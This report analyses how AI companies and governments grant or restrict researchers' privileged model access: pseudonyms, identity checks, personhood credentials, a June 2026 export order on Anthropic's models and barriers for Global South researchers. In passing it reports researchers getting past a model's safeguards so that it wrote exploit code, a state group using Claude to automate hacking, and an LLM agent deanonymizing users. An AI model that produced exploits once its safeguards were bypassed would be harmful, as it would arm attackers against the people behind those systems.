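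In 2023 kaiokendev, bloc97 and emozilla worked out ways for open models to process longer texts than they were trained on. These models track each word's position with a set of rotations, some fast and some slow. Kaiokendev slowed all the rotations equally so that a longer text fitted the range used in training, as a team of named researchers did at about the same time. This blurs the order of nearby words, so bloc97 proposed on Reddit slowing the fast rotations less than the slow ones. Emozilla's version adjusts the amount of slowing as the text grows.

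*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) credits all three by handle and reports that Code Llama used bloc97's method and Qwen 7B used emozilla's. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), later models, including DeepSeek-V3, use the improved method that Peng and colleagues built on this work. *YaRN* lists its first two authors' email names as bloc and emozilla, so they evidently weren't using their handles to hide their identities.

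In the third case, in February 2026, the pseudonymous researcher vmfunc and two others examined Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Rage reported that they found 2,456 publicly accessible files of Persona's code on a server authorized for US government use. Outside experts, one of them also pseudonymous, largely confirmed the technical findings, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI’s KYC Partner Persona Faces Allegations of Sharing User Crypto Data*.

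The experts did not determine what the system was for. The researchers' most serious allegation, described by DL News, was that Persona passed users' data to a bureau of the US Treasury. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied that the company had any active partnerships with federal agencies. He also published the correspondence with vmfunc and agreed to answer the group's 18 questions, though 11 were still unanswered when PiunikaWeb (2026) last updated its report.

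These cases were picked in hindsight because they succeeded, and none involved privileged access, because the researchers used open models or public files. They are good evidence that pseudonymous researchers can do useful work, but they can't show how often such applicants would misuse a restricted model.

### What a legal name is for

A company can use an applicant's legal name to deter misuse, keep out people it has banned, and limit each person to one account. A pseudonym that a researcher has used for years can do only part of this.

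An established pseudonym provides some deterrence because its owner has a reputation to lose. Suppose that reputation is worth $50,000 to its owner, and someone who misuses access has a 50% chance of being caught. The expected loss is $25,000, which may be enough to stop a researcher from selling a confidential test result for $5,000, but it won't stop someone who expects a million-dollar ransom from a hospital. Knowing a researcher's legal name adds the threat of prison and lawsuits.

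Pseudonyms make it harder to keep out banned people, who can choose new ones. Banning a pseudonym helps only if newcomers start with little access and have to earn more, so that the banned person loses years of work. Pseudonyms also can't limit people to one account, because one person can maintain several handles for years. Computer scientists call posing as many people a Sybil attack. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a proof that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities.

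### Letting someone else check the name

Bug bounty platforms have the longest experience of paying people they know by a handle. HackerOne, one of the largest, tells new hackers in *Create an Account* that they can use a pseudonym. But *Tax Forms*, also from HackerOne, says that to get paid they need a tax form and an identity check in the same name, and that they can't send the money to a third party. HackerOne explained in an incident report about a 2019 error that it keeps these records in a payment system separate from the main platform. The public can therefore know a hacker only by a handle while the payment system holds their tax form and the results of sanctions checks.

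In 2026 HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd began requiring the identity check earlier, before a hacker can submit a report to most paid programs. Bugcrowd had seen large numbers of poor reports from new or rotating accounts, and people using several accounts to get around its penalties. Both platforms still accept reports without ID for programs that don't pay. HackenProof, a smaller platform, lets each customer decide whether to check researchers' identities, according to Demirska's *No Anonymous Risk*.

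HackerOne's *ID Verification* describes how the platform checks a hacker's identity. The hacker shows a physical ID, and sometimes takes a selfie, for Veriff, a specialist company. HackerOne then approves the account for 12 months, and each person can verify only one account. The company whose software the hacker tests plays no part in the check, and can reach the hacker through a forwarding address that hides the real one.

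An AI company could use the same arrangement. The researcher would give the checker a passport, and the AI company would receive only a handle and the word "verified". If the checker also gave each person a permanent random number, the company could recognize a banned user who returned under a new handle. The separation is weaker at present because Anthropic can, when it needs to, view the images that Persona holds. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *We need to talk about org verification* that OpenAI can also retrieve ID details from Persona.

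The checker's list of names and handles is the weak point, because thieves could steal it and a court or government could demand it. A verified person could also sell or lend an account. HackerOne permanently bans anyone it catches getting another person to verify for them. The check can also fail the people who most need a pseudonym. HackerOne makes no exceptions for unsupported documents and tells applicants not to use a VPN, which hides a user's location and traffic. Someone watched by their own government may have good reason to use one.

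### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without a name attached. Adler and colleagues described the general idea in 2024, drawing on existing proof-of-personhood systems and on anonymous credentials, which date from the 1980s. They require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody can use it to link the holder's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services work together.

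Suppose Inês Duarte, the invented applicant, wants to approach an AI company under a handle.

1. She shows an issuer, such as a tax office, that she is a real person who doesn't yet have its credential.
2. The issuer puts a credential on her phone.
3. When she applies, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she has a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The company receives a code that is always the same for her there but different on every other service.
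5. If the company bans her, it blocks the code, and she can't use the same credential to open another account.

The company learns only that a real person has applied and hasn't used this credential there before. If it accepts three issuers, one researcher could have up to three accounts. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers to a single one, which would have too much power over who can take part online.

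World, a private operator that scans people's irises, probably comes closest to this design. It counts about 18 million verified people, and its proofs include a separate code for each context. To make credentials harder to pass on, World has drafted a system that checks the user's face again in a secure part of a cloud server. *BioBind* (2026) points out that this part of the server has access to the raw biometric data, so users have to trust it.

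The European Union is building on government identity instead. Every member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each service, but under the current design a user can delete one and get another, so a company couldn't use these pseudonyms to enforce a ban or limit each person to one account. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for the wallets, but the reference app doesn't enable them.

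Porcelli proposes a workaround in which an issuer checks the person's wallet and gives them a fixed number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. Once wallets allow each person only one pseudonym at the issuer, this would limit how often one person can appear on a site. But the site couldn't recognize a returning visitor, so an AI company couldn't use the tokens alone to ban anyone.

The most obvious failure is that people rent out their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, verified people with tests that everyone took at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and some participants were paid for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people, at a median price of $25, for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks. Access to a model that can break into a bank would be worth far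 more than $25 to a criminal, and blocking the credential afterwards would mainly punish the person who rented it out.

Court orders are less of a threat in a well-designed system, because the issuer doesn't know which account is Duarte's. But a government that issues credentials knows who has one and may be able to revoke it. The AI company also has her application and prompts, which could identify her.

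Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this risk on 338 Hacker News users who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and wrongly identified 25, for $1 to $4 each. These users were easier to find than people who try to hide. But the agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, which are more like a research proposal. The same technique may also slightly deter pseudonymous researchers from misusing their access, since they can be less sure of staying hidden.

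### Reputation and vouching

A researcher could also use a reputation earned on a bug bounty platform. GitHub (2026) already requires a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a hacker's past reports, though newcomers can make up to four submissions first. An AI company could ask an applicant to prove control of a HackerOne account and then check its score. The company would learn the applicant's handle and record, but not their legal name.

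A bug bounty score, like any track record, shows skill better than honesty. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that a bug hunter whom T-Mobile had paid $1,000 for reporting a flaw also ran a doxing service, which exposes people's private information. An account can also be sold along with its reputation. HackerOne makes this harder by forbidding transfers and locking the name on the tax form, but an owner can still share the password. A court could get the owner's name from the platform. A bug bounty score is also no use to someone like nostalgebraist, whose best work had nothing to do with security flaws.

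Vouching suits pseudonymous researchers better. A known researcher may have worked with one for years and can judge their competence and character without knowing their legal name. The company learns the pseudonymous researcher's handle and who is vouching for them. The nearest existing example may be the software project Node.js, which in February 2026 stopped accepting HackerOne reports from newcomers without a Signal score. These newcomers now have to contact its security team personally, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*.

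A patient attacker can deceive a sponsor or pay for an endorsement, and a court can question the sponsor. Fake researchers can also vouch for one another. One defense, SybilGuard, limits how many accounts a system accepts through each link to real people, because a cluster of fake accounts usually has few such links. This limit could also exclude a small group of genuine researchers whom nobody else knows.

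The table compares how well each substitute does the work of a legal name, assuming that nobody sells or lends an account.

| Substitute | Deters misuse | Keeps out banned people | Limits people to one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party identity check | Yes, if the checker keeps the name | Yes | Yes |
| Personhood credential | Only through loss of access | Yes, once every credential the person holds is blocked | One per accepted issuer |
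| Bug bounty reputation | Partly | Only if the platform checks identity | Only if the platform checks identity |
| Vouching | Partly | If sponsors recognize them | No |

### When investigators need a name

The best argument for requiring legal names is that banning the user is not enough for some serious misuse. If an approved user shuts down a hospital's infusion pumps, the police need to find that person, and the victims need someone to sue. Adler and colleagues concede that a lawsuit over harm by an AI agent depends on identifying whoever is behind the agent, which a personhood credential alone doesn't do.

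Sanctions law is another problem, because it forbids companies to deal with certain people, and a company can't check a pseudonym against a list of names. Trying to comply can lead companies to exclude people broadly. In 2022 HackerOne paused all communications and transactions with hackers based in Ukraine, Russia or Belarus, citing sanctions and export controls. One Belarusian hacker claimed to have lost $25,000, according to GBHackers.

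A third-party checker can largely meet both needs. It could compare the researcher's name with the sanctions lists, report only that there was no match, and keep the name sealed unless a court ordered its release. Some companies might still decide that the law requires them to hold the name themselves. A hostile government could also try to get the name through the same court procedure as the police. Using a checker in a country with independent courts would reduce that risk but not remove it.

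How much risk a researcher should have to accept depends on what the access would let them do. For $1,000 in credits on an ordinary public model, the main danger is that someone will claim them several times, and a personhood credential would largely prevent that. For a model that will write working exploits, it's reasonable to insist that someone outside the company can connect the handle to a person.

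## Nationality, residence and export controls

Governments and AI companies also restrict access by citizenship, country of residence and who owns an applicant's employer. Applicants can't quickly change any of these, though they can improve a weak proposal or buy a security key. The most powerful of these restrictions come from US export law. In June 2026 the US government used that law to bar foreigners everywhere from Anthropic's two newest models, and Americans lost access to them too.

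### How export law applies to people

The Export Administration Regulations control what people may send out of the United States or share with foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover nearly everything in the country and American products anywhere in the world, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Covered items don't always need a license. That usually depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and why.

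The regulations also cover "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, such as the design of a chip-making machine. Published information is exempt. So is fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions, so most university science needs no license, even in labs with many foreign students.

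Export controls also apply inside a country, because people can learn controlled information there and take it abroad. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a visiting French engineer, the law treats this as an export to France, called a "deemed export". The company needs a license only if it would need one to send the same technology to France. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies this rule to any "foreign person" in the United States. The rule also covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run.

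US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) are not foreign persons, and neither are some refugees and people with asylum. For everyone else, the export rules normally go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom, whom the rules treat as British even during a visit to the United States. The separate US rules for military technology are stricter because they count every country whose citizenship a person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

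Items that need a license are normally on a public list. But the bureau can also tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transfer now needs a license. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and the bureau had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip exports to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that these letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that license applications get (S&P Global, 2026). This speed is useful when a dangerous shipment is about to leave, but the people who lose access may never see the rule or the reasons for it.

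### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had stronger safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to provide either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

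Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Asking users for ID wouldn't have solved the problem that evening, because a driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship and a British passport doesn't show whether its owner has a green card.

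The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon and said the government had imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

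In the letter, Lutnick instead cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This is a more natural reason for a nationality rule, but it fits the events less well. If Fable's safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure just as easily, and the order left Americans legally free to use the model. Export law was probably just the fastest tool the government had.

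More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and for the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

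On June 26, Lutnick eased the order with a second letter. It lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under export controls. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

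The exemption for foreign employees, as quoted in the press, excluded no nationality, so a Chinese citizen at an approved bank could apparently use Mythos 5, while a Canadian at an unlisted university could not. Within two weeks the government had gone from judging individuals by citizenship to judging their employers, much as an affiliation requirement does.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards for future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and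 promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Kessler later told lawmakers that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process for previewing new models. The administration reportedly finalized the framework for that process in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Foreign researchers therefore can't read the rules that may determine their access to new models.

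### Is a model's reply an export?

Sending a copy of Mythos' weights abroad would fit the ordinary idea of an export fairly well if Anthropic did it. The June order went further by covering people who only type a question and read the reply while the weights stay on a server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border in that case as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

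The bureau's earlier positions are the main evidence against calling this an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which merely potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it, though legislatures sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

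One argument for the government is that the replies can be technology. If Fable wrote part of a hacking tool that export law controls, the reply could be information necessary to develop that tool, and the user would certainly have received it. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the letter required a license for the models, not for dangerous replies, and it didn't identify any controlled item that the replies would help to make. Most replies, such as corrections to an essay, wouldn't help to make a controlled item.

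The government could also point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can rebuild some of a model's abilities from its answers, selling access resembles handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled programmer can also work backward from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Distillation also takes far more questions than a typical researcher asks, so limiting the number of questions would address it more precisely than banning foreigners.

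Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same part of the law. The second power concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also covered Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but calls a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

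On balance, the critics have the better legal argument about ordinary users. The government's case is much stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, yet they were among the first people it exempted. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, alleging "existential" harm to its business (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the urgency, so a court may never settle the matter.

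### A British postdoc in Ohio

Tom Reed, an invented example, is a British citizen working as a postdoc at a university in Ohio on a temporary visa. He uses Fable 5 to debug the code for his experiments.

Before June 12, he needed no license, because the bureau's opinions treated such use as remote access to software. But if a colleague had shown him the secret design of a controlled sensor, that would have counted as an export to the United Kingdom under the deemed-export rule. The university would then have needed a license if sending the design there required one.

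From June 12, Anthropic needed a license to let Reed use Fable. The order made no exception for allies, even close ones such as Britain, although the concern stated in the letter was about countries such as China and Russia. After June 26, he could have used Mythos 5 if his university had been on the approved list. A British student there who wasn't also an employee might not have qualified, because the exemption was for employees. Reed got Fable back on July 1 on the same terms as before.

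If Reed had held a green card, he would not have been a foreign person, and the order would not have applied to his work in Ohio. He would still have lost access to Fable, because Anthropic couldn't tell him apart from users the order covered. A pending green card application makes no difference. Permanent residence, or even US citizenship, would not necessarily have helped him on a trip to London, because the letter also required a license for any destination outside the United States.

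### Rules on residence and ownership

AI companies had their own geographic limits long before the June order. Anthropic does not offer its services in certain countries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This rule is based on location, so it doesn't exclude an Iranian citizen who lives in Toronto. Researchers in a supported country may still lack access for practical reasons such as cost.

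A company can get around such a list by opening a subsidiary somewhere else. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any company in which firms from unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly, as RTÉ reported. Suppose a Beijing firm owns 30% of a Singapore start-up directly and another 30% through a wholly owned Hong Kong subsidiary. Its total stake is 60%, so the start-up loses access, even if all the start-up's employees are Singaporean.

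Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the restrictions on the grounds that Chinese law can force companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic probably takes the risk seriously if it is willing to give up that much revenue, though the restrictions also keep its models away from some competitors.

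One weakness of the ownership rule is that a Chinese firm that holds 49% of a start-up and appoints its chief executive may have more influence than one that holds 51% and leaves the managers alone. A fixed threshold is at least predictable, since a start-up can work out from its share register whether it qualifies.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to apply a more flexible criterion, which was whether a government could compel an organization to share its access. This addressed the danger more directly than citizenship or share ownership. But almost every government can order a company to hand over something, so Anthropic had to judge how far each government would go and whether a company could resist in court. Applicants couldn't predict that judgment from the criterion alone. The criterion did at least apply to organizations rather than individual employees. An organization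 applies once and its administrators choose the users, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, so a Russian engineer at a Dutch security firm wasn't automatically a problem.

Anthropic's official rules for AI for Science, which awards research credits, also bar legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and three Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine from entering. The rules don't define legal residence, so a Chinese doctoral student on a temporary visa in Germany might reasonably think they are a legal resident of both countries or of neither. This matters because Anthropic can require winners to sign an affidavit that they complied with the rules.

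These credits give access only to the ordinary models, so the danger from any one winner is small. The exclusion may have more to do with sanctions and Anthropic's lack of service in most of these places than with a judgment about the researchers.

### The NIH data rule and China's draft

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made a comparable rule for data. Since April 2025 it has barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories, which hold sensitive data such as research participants' genomes. These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

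The NIH rule is harsh on scientists in those countries, since someone who studies childhood cancer in Shanghai loses access to the data whatever their record. But it is clearer than the June order. The NIH published the list of countries, so researchers can check whether the rule applies to them. It is also clear what they receive, because they can often download the data, and nobody can take back a genome once a foreign government has a copy. Anthropic can cut off a model user at any time, which makes a sweeping ban on model access harder to justify.

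The table applies the rules to four invented applicants. It assumes that the June order is in force without the later exemptions.

| Applicant | June 2026 order | AI for Science residence rule | Anthropic's regional and ownership rules | NIH rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen settled in Portugal, at a university in Lisbon | Needs a license | Eligible | Allowed | Allowed |
| Canadian citizen settled in Shanghai, at a university there | Needs a license | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
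| Portuguese engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Lisbon | Needs a license | Eligible | Excluded | Not excluded by location |
| British citizen with a green card, at a university in Ohio | No license needed | Eligible | Allowed | Allowed |

China also proposed controls on October 16, 2026, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company might need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad. But the draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of use that the American order targeted. It also exempts technology that is already public, so a researcher in the United States could keep using a Chinese model that anyone can download. The final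 list may differ. Until it takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

### Does nationality predict misuse?

Nationality can be some evidence of risk, because some governments run large hacking operations and can order their citizens to help, or threaten their relatives at home. An honest applicant may still face this pressure, so a clean record and a good reference don't rule it out. But the average risk for a nationality is weak evidence about any one applicant.

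Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, 1,000 of them from a country of concern, and that one in 200 of those 1,000 would misuse it, willingly or under pressure, compared with one in 3,000 of the other applicants. Nationality would then be a very strong predictor, since applicants from that country would be 15 times as likely to misuse access. Refusing all of them would stop five of the eight people who would misuse it, but would also turn away 995 who would not.

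Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on what the access can do. The ban passes the test at the earlier cutoff of about one in a thousand, which applies when the harm is a thousand times the benefit. It fails if the harm is only a hundred times the benefit, because the cutoff is then about one in a hundred. The same rule could therefore be sensible for a model that writes working exploits but unreasonable for $1,000 in credits. The rates used here are invented, and there appear to be no public figures to replace them.

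The ban also works only if the people it is meant to exclude obey it. A state agency can recruit a citizen of another country, set up a front company or steal an approved user's password. RUSI notes that, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The model was Claude, which Anthropic's terms already barred in China. The case confirms that the threat is real, but it also suggests that country rules stop spies less reliably than they stop academics.

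Excluding foreign nationals does a lot of harm because so many AI researchers work outside their own country. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees could exclude people a company needs to fix its model's flaws, and would make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. Exclusion also reduces outside scrutiny: the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June order made no exception for it. A university team with foreign members would have to leave them out of part of the work or stop using the model altogether.

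A ban on foreigners also gives allies a reason to build or use other models. RUSI describes the shutdown as proof that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight, and expects it to strengthen European efforts to build their own. Other countries may turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights. American companies can no longer monitor or cut off users who switch.

A rule based on the applicant's institution, and on who could compel that institution, would have met the June order's stated concern about military intelligence with much less harm. In the order's defense, it was temporary, and the government relaxed it quickly once it had assurances. Citizenship is easier to justify as a criterion for a few kinds of access, such as copying a model's weights or working with classified information, where a mistake would be permanent.

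During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can identify which users are foreign nationals, it could comply with a similar future order by cutting off only them. Americans would keep their access, but this would also remove much of the pressure to lift the order, because most of the people who lost access would be unable to vote in the United States.

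## Barriers for researchers in the Global South

The Global South is a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers there can struggle to get privileged access even where no law or country list excludes them. For example, OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* includes Algeria, Angola and Bangladesh, so the list doesn't stop researchers there from using OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). But OpenAI also expects applicants to its research programs to have documents, payment methods and institutional backing that are harder to get in some countries.

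### Practical obstacles

Nasrin Akter, a hypothetical lecturer at a small university in Bangladesh, wants to test whether chatbots will write scam messages in Sylheti. Sylheti is a low-resource language, so models have had little text in it to learn from.

Akter may first have to prove who she is. For some models and programs, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original physical ID from a supported country, not a scan or digital ID. An organization may also need a tax or registration number and documents that match official records. If Akter fails, OpenAI can't manually override the result and won't explain it in detail. In the forum post *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a solo developer complained that the check appeared to succeed but then showed a rejection, with no way to retry. One complaint can't show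 whether IDs from poorer countries fail more often, and OpenAI doesn't appear to publish failure rates by country.

Paying for access is another problem, because AI companies generally set their prices in dollars. If the Bangladeshi taka loses a fifth of its dollar value, a research budget in taka buys a fifth less access. High subscription cost was the most common barrier in *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026), a survey of 36 people, but only three of them were born and worked in the Global South. Free credits mostly avoid the problem, but a researcher on OpenAI's free tier still needs a valid payment card to qualify for higher usage limits, and OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card.

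Credits also buy less in low-resource languages. Companies charge by the token, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in these languages than in English. Suppose a short test costs one cent in English and three cents in Sylheti. OpenAI's maximum grant of $1,000 would then pay for 100,000 tests in English or about 33,000 in Sylheti, which is still plenty. But if Akter tested an AI agent that used 100 times as many tokens per task, she could afford only about 330 tests in Sylheti.

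Reviewers may not know Akter's university. OpenAI launched free accounts for academics in July 2026 but limited them to selected universities "with a high level of research activity", according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The current rules require an "eligible academic institution", a term OpenAI's guide for applicants does not define. A small foreign university takes longer to check than a famous one, so a busy reviewer may be tempted to reject the application. Her university probably also lacks the service agreement that OpenAI requires for its special-access program in the life sciences.

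If a researcher in the Global South wins credits from OpenAI, they expire after 12 months. OpenAI doesn't extend or top up grants, so she has to apply again. The same rule applies everywhere, but a rich university can pay for the months between grants.

### Who receives access

There appears to be no public breakdown by country of who applies for and who receives OpenAI's or Anthropic's research credits. The available lists cover other programs, such as NextGenAI, through which OpenAI provides research funding and access to frontier models. *Global Higher Education LLM Landscape* (Bacsich, 2026) names NextGenAI's 13 founding universities. Eleven are American, and the others are Oxford and Sciences Po in Paris.

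OpenAI's education agreements reach further, with Jordan, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago among the first eight countries, and six Indian institutions arranging ChatGPT accounts for their whole campuses. The accounts are for ordinary teaching and research, with no reduction in safeguards. Bacsich compiled the survey with an AI agent, searched only in English and focused on high- and upper-middle-income countries, so it contains little about most of Africa. In 2025, OpenAI also gave 11 Indian nonprofits API credits for building services, not for testing models (Aryan, 2025, *OpenAI to provide fresh API credits to 11 Indian non-profit organisations*).

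By August 2026, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 free academic accounts, and held a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000. In November it expanded the program to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* included a map of waitlist signups by country. A matching map of awards would show whether the eligibility rules filter out some regions, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

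African researchers sometimes get credits. OpenAI supported three of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, but a study of completed projects can't show how many researchers OpenAI turned down or how many never applied.

### Who controls an evaluation

Adan and colleagues examined how much control African researchers have when they take part in testing AI. Their framework, PAAI, has four parts:

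- Power includes two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
- Access covers the terms on which researchers can use those resources, such as who is eligible, how long access lasts and whether they run the model themselves.
- Adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the test's purpose, and whether the test fits the place it is meant to inform.
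- Independence is whether researchers can choose what to test, publish what they find and continue the work without needing anyone's approval or goodwill.

The team searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for projects from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have public documents covering at least two parts of the framework. Three researchers coded every project separately with a shared codebook, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

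| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | African researchers' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive collaboration** | | | |
| Joint test of safeguards in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Joint test of AI agents | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google test of medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound AI | External | External | Not assessed |
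| **Dependent innovation** | | | |
| Uhura, a test of science questions and truthfulness | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages | African | External | Partial |
| Kenyan critique of a medical AI test | African | None used | For the critique only |
| Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | African | None used | For the analysis only |
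| **Constrained independence** | | | |
| InkubaLM, a South African language model | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |

In extractive collaboration, Africans supply data or labor for a project that others largely control. Hospitals in five African countries contributed scans of 120 patients to the Barcelona study. The paper credits ten co-authors at African institutions with collecting images, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis.

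In dependent innovation, Africans design the evaluation but either rely on other people's resources to run it or don't run any models. IrokoBench, for instance, used five short-term sources of money, credits and other support.

Researchers with constrained independence control their project's design and at least some of its resources, but have too little money or labor to do more. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on high-end GPUs, which it paid for with a foundation grant. The South African team behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. It used paid cloud services and university computers, and volunteers labeled the tweets.

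Adan and colleagues' main result is that African researchers who designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They describe the result as a documented pattern, not a statistical finding.

The highest ratings also depend on counting a grant fully as the researchers' own resource but company credits only partly. This helps explain why Sunbird, which had a grant, rates higher than InkubaLM, whose developer, Lelapa AI, had free Microsoft credits. The distinction is reasonable because Microsoft could withdraw the credits during the project, but Sunbird also depends on its funder to renew the grant.

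### Kenya in the joint tests

Kenya is the only African member of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test AI models. The network has published three joint tests. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). That report doesn't identify the other members' roles.

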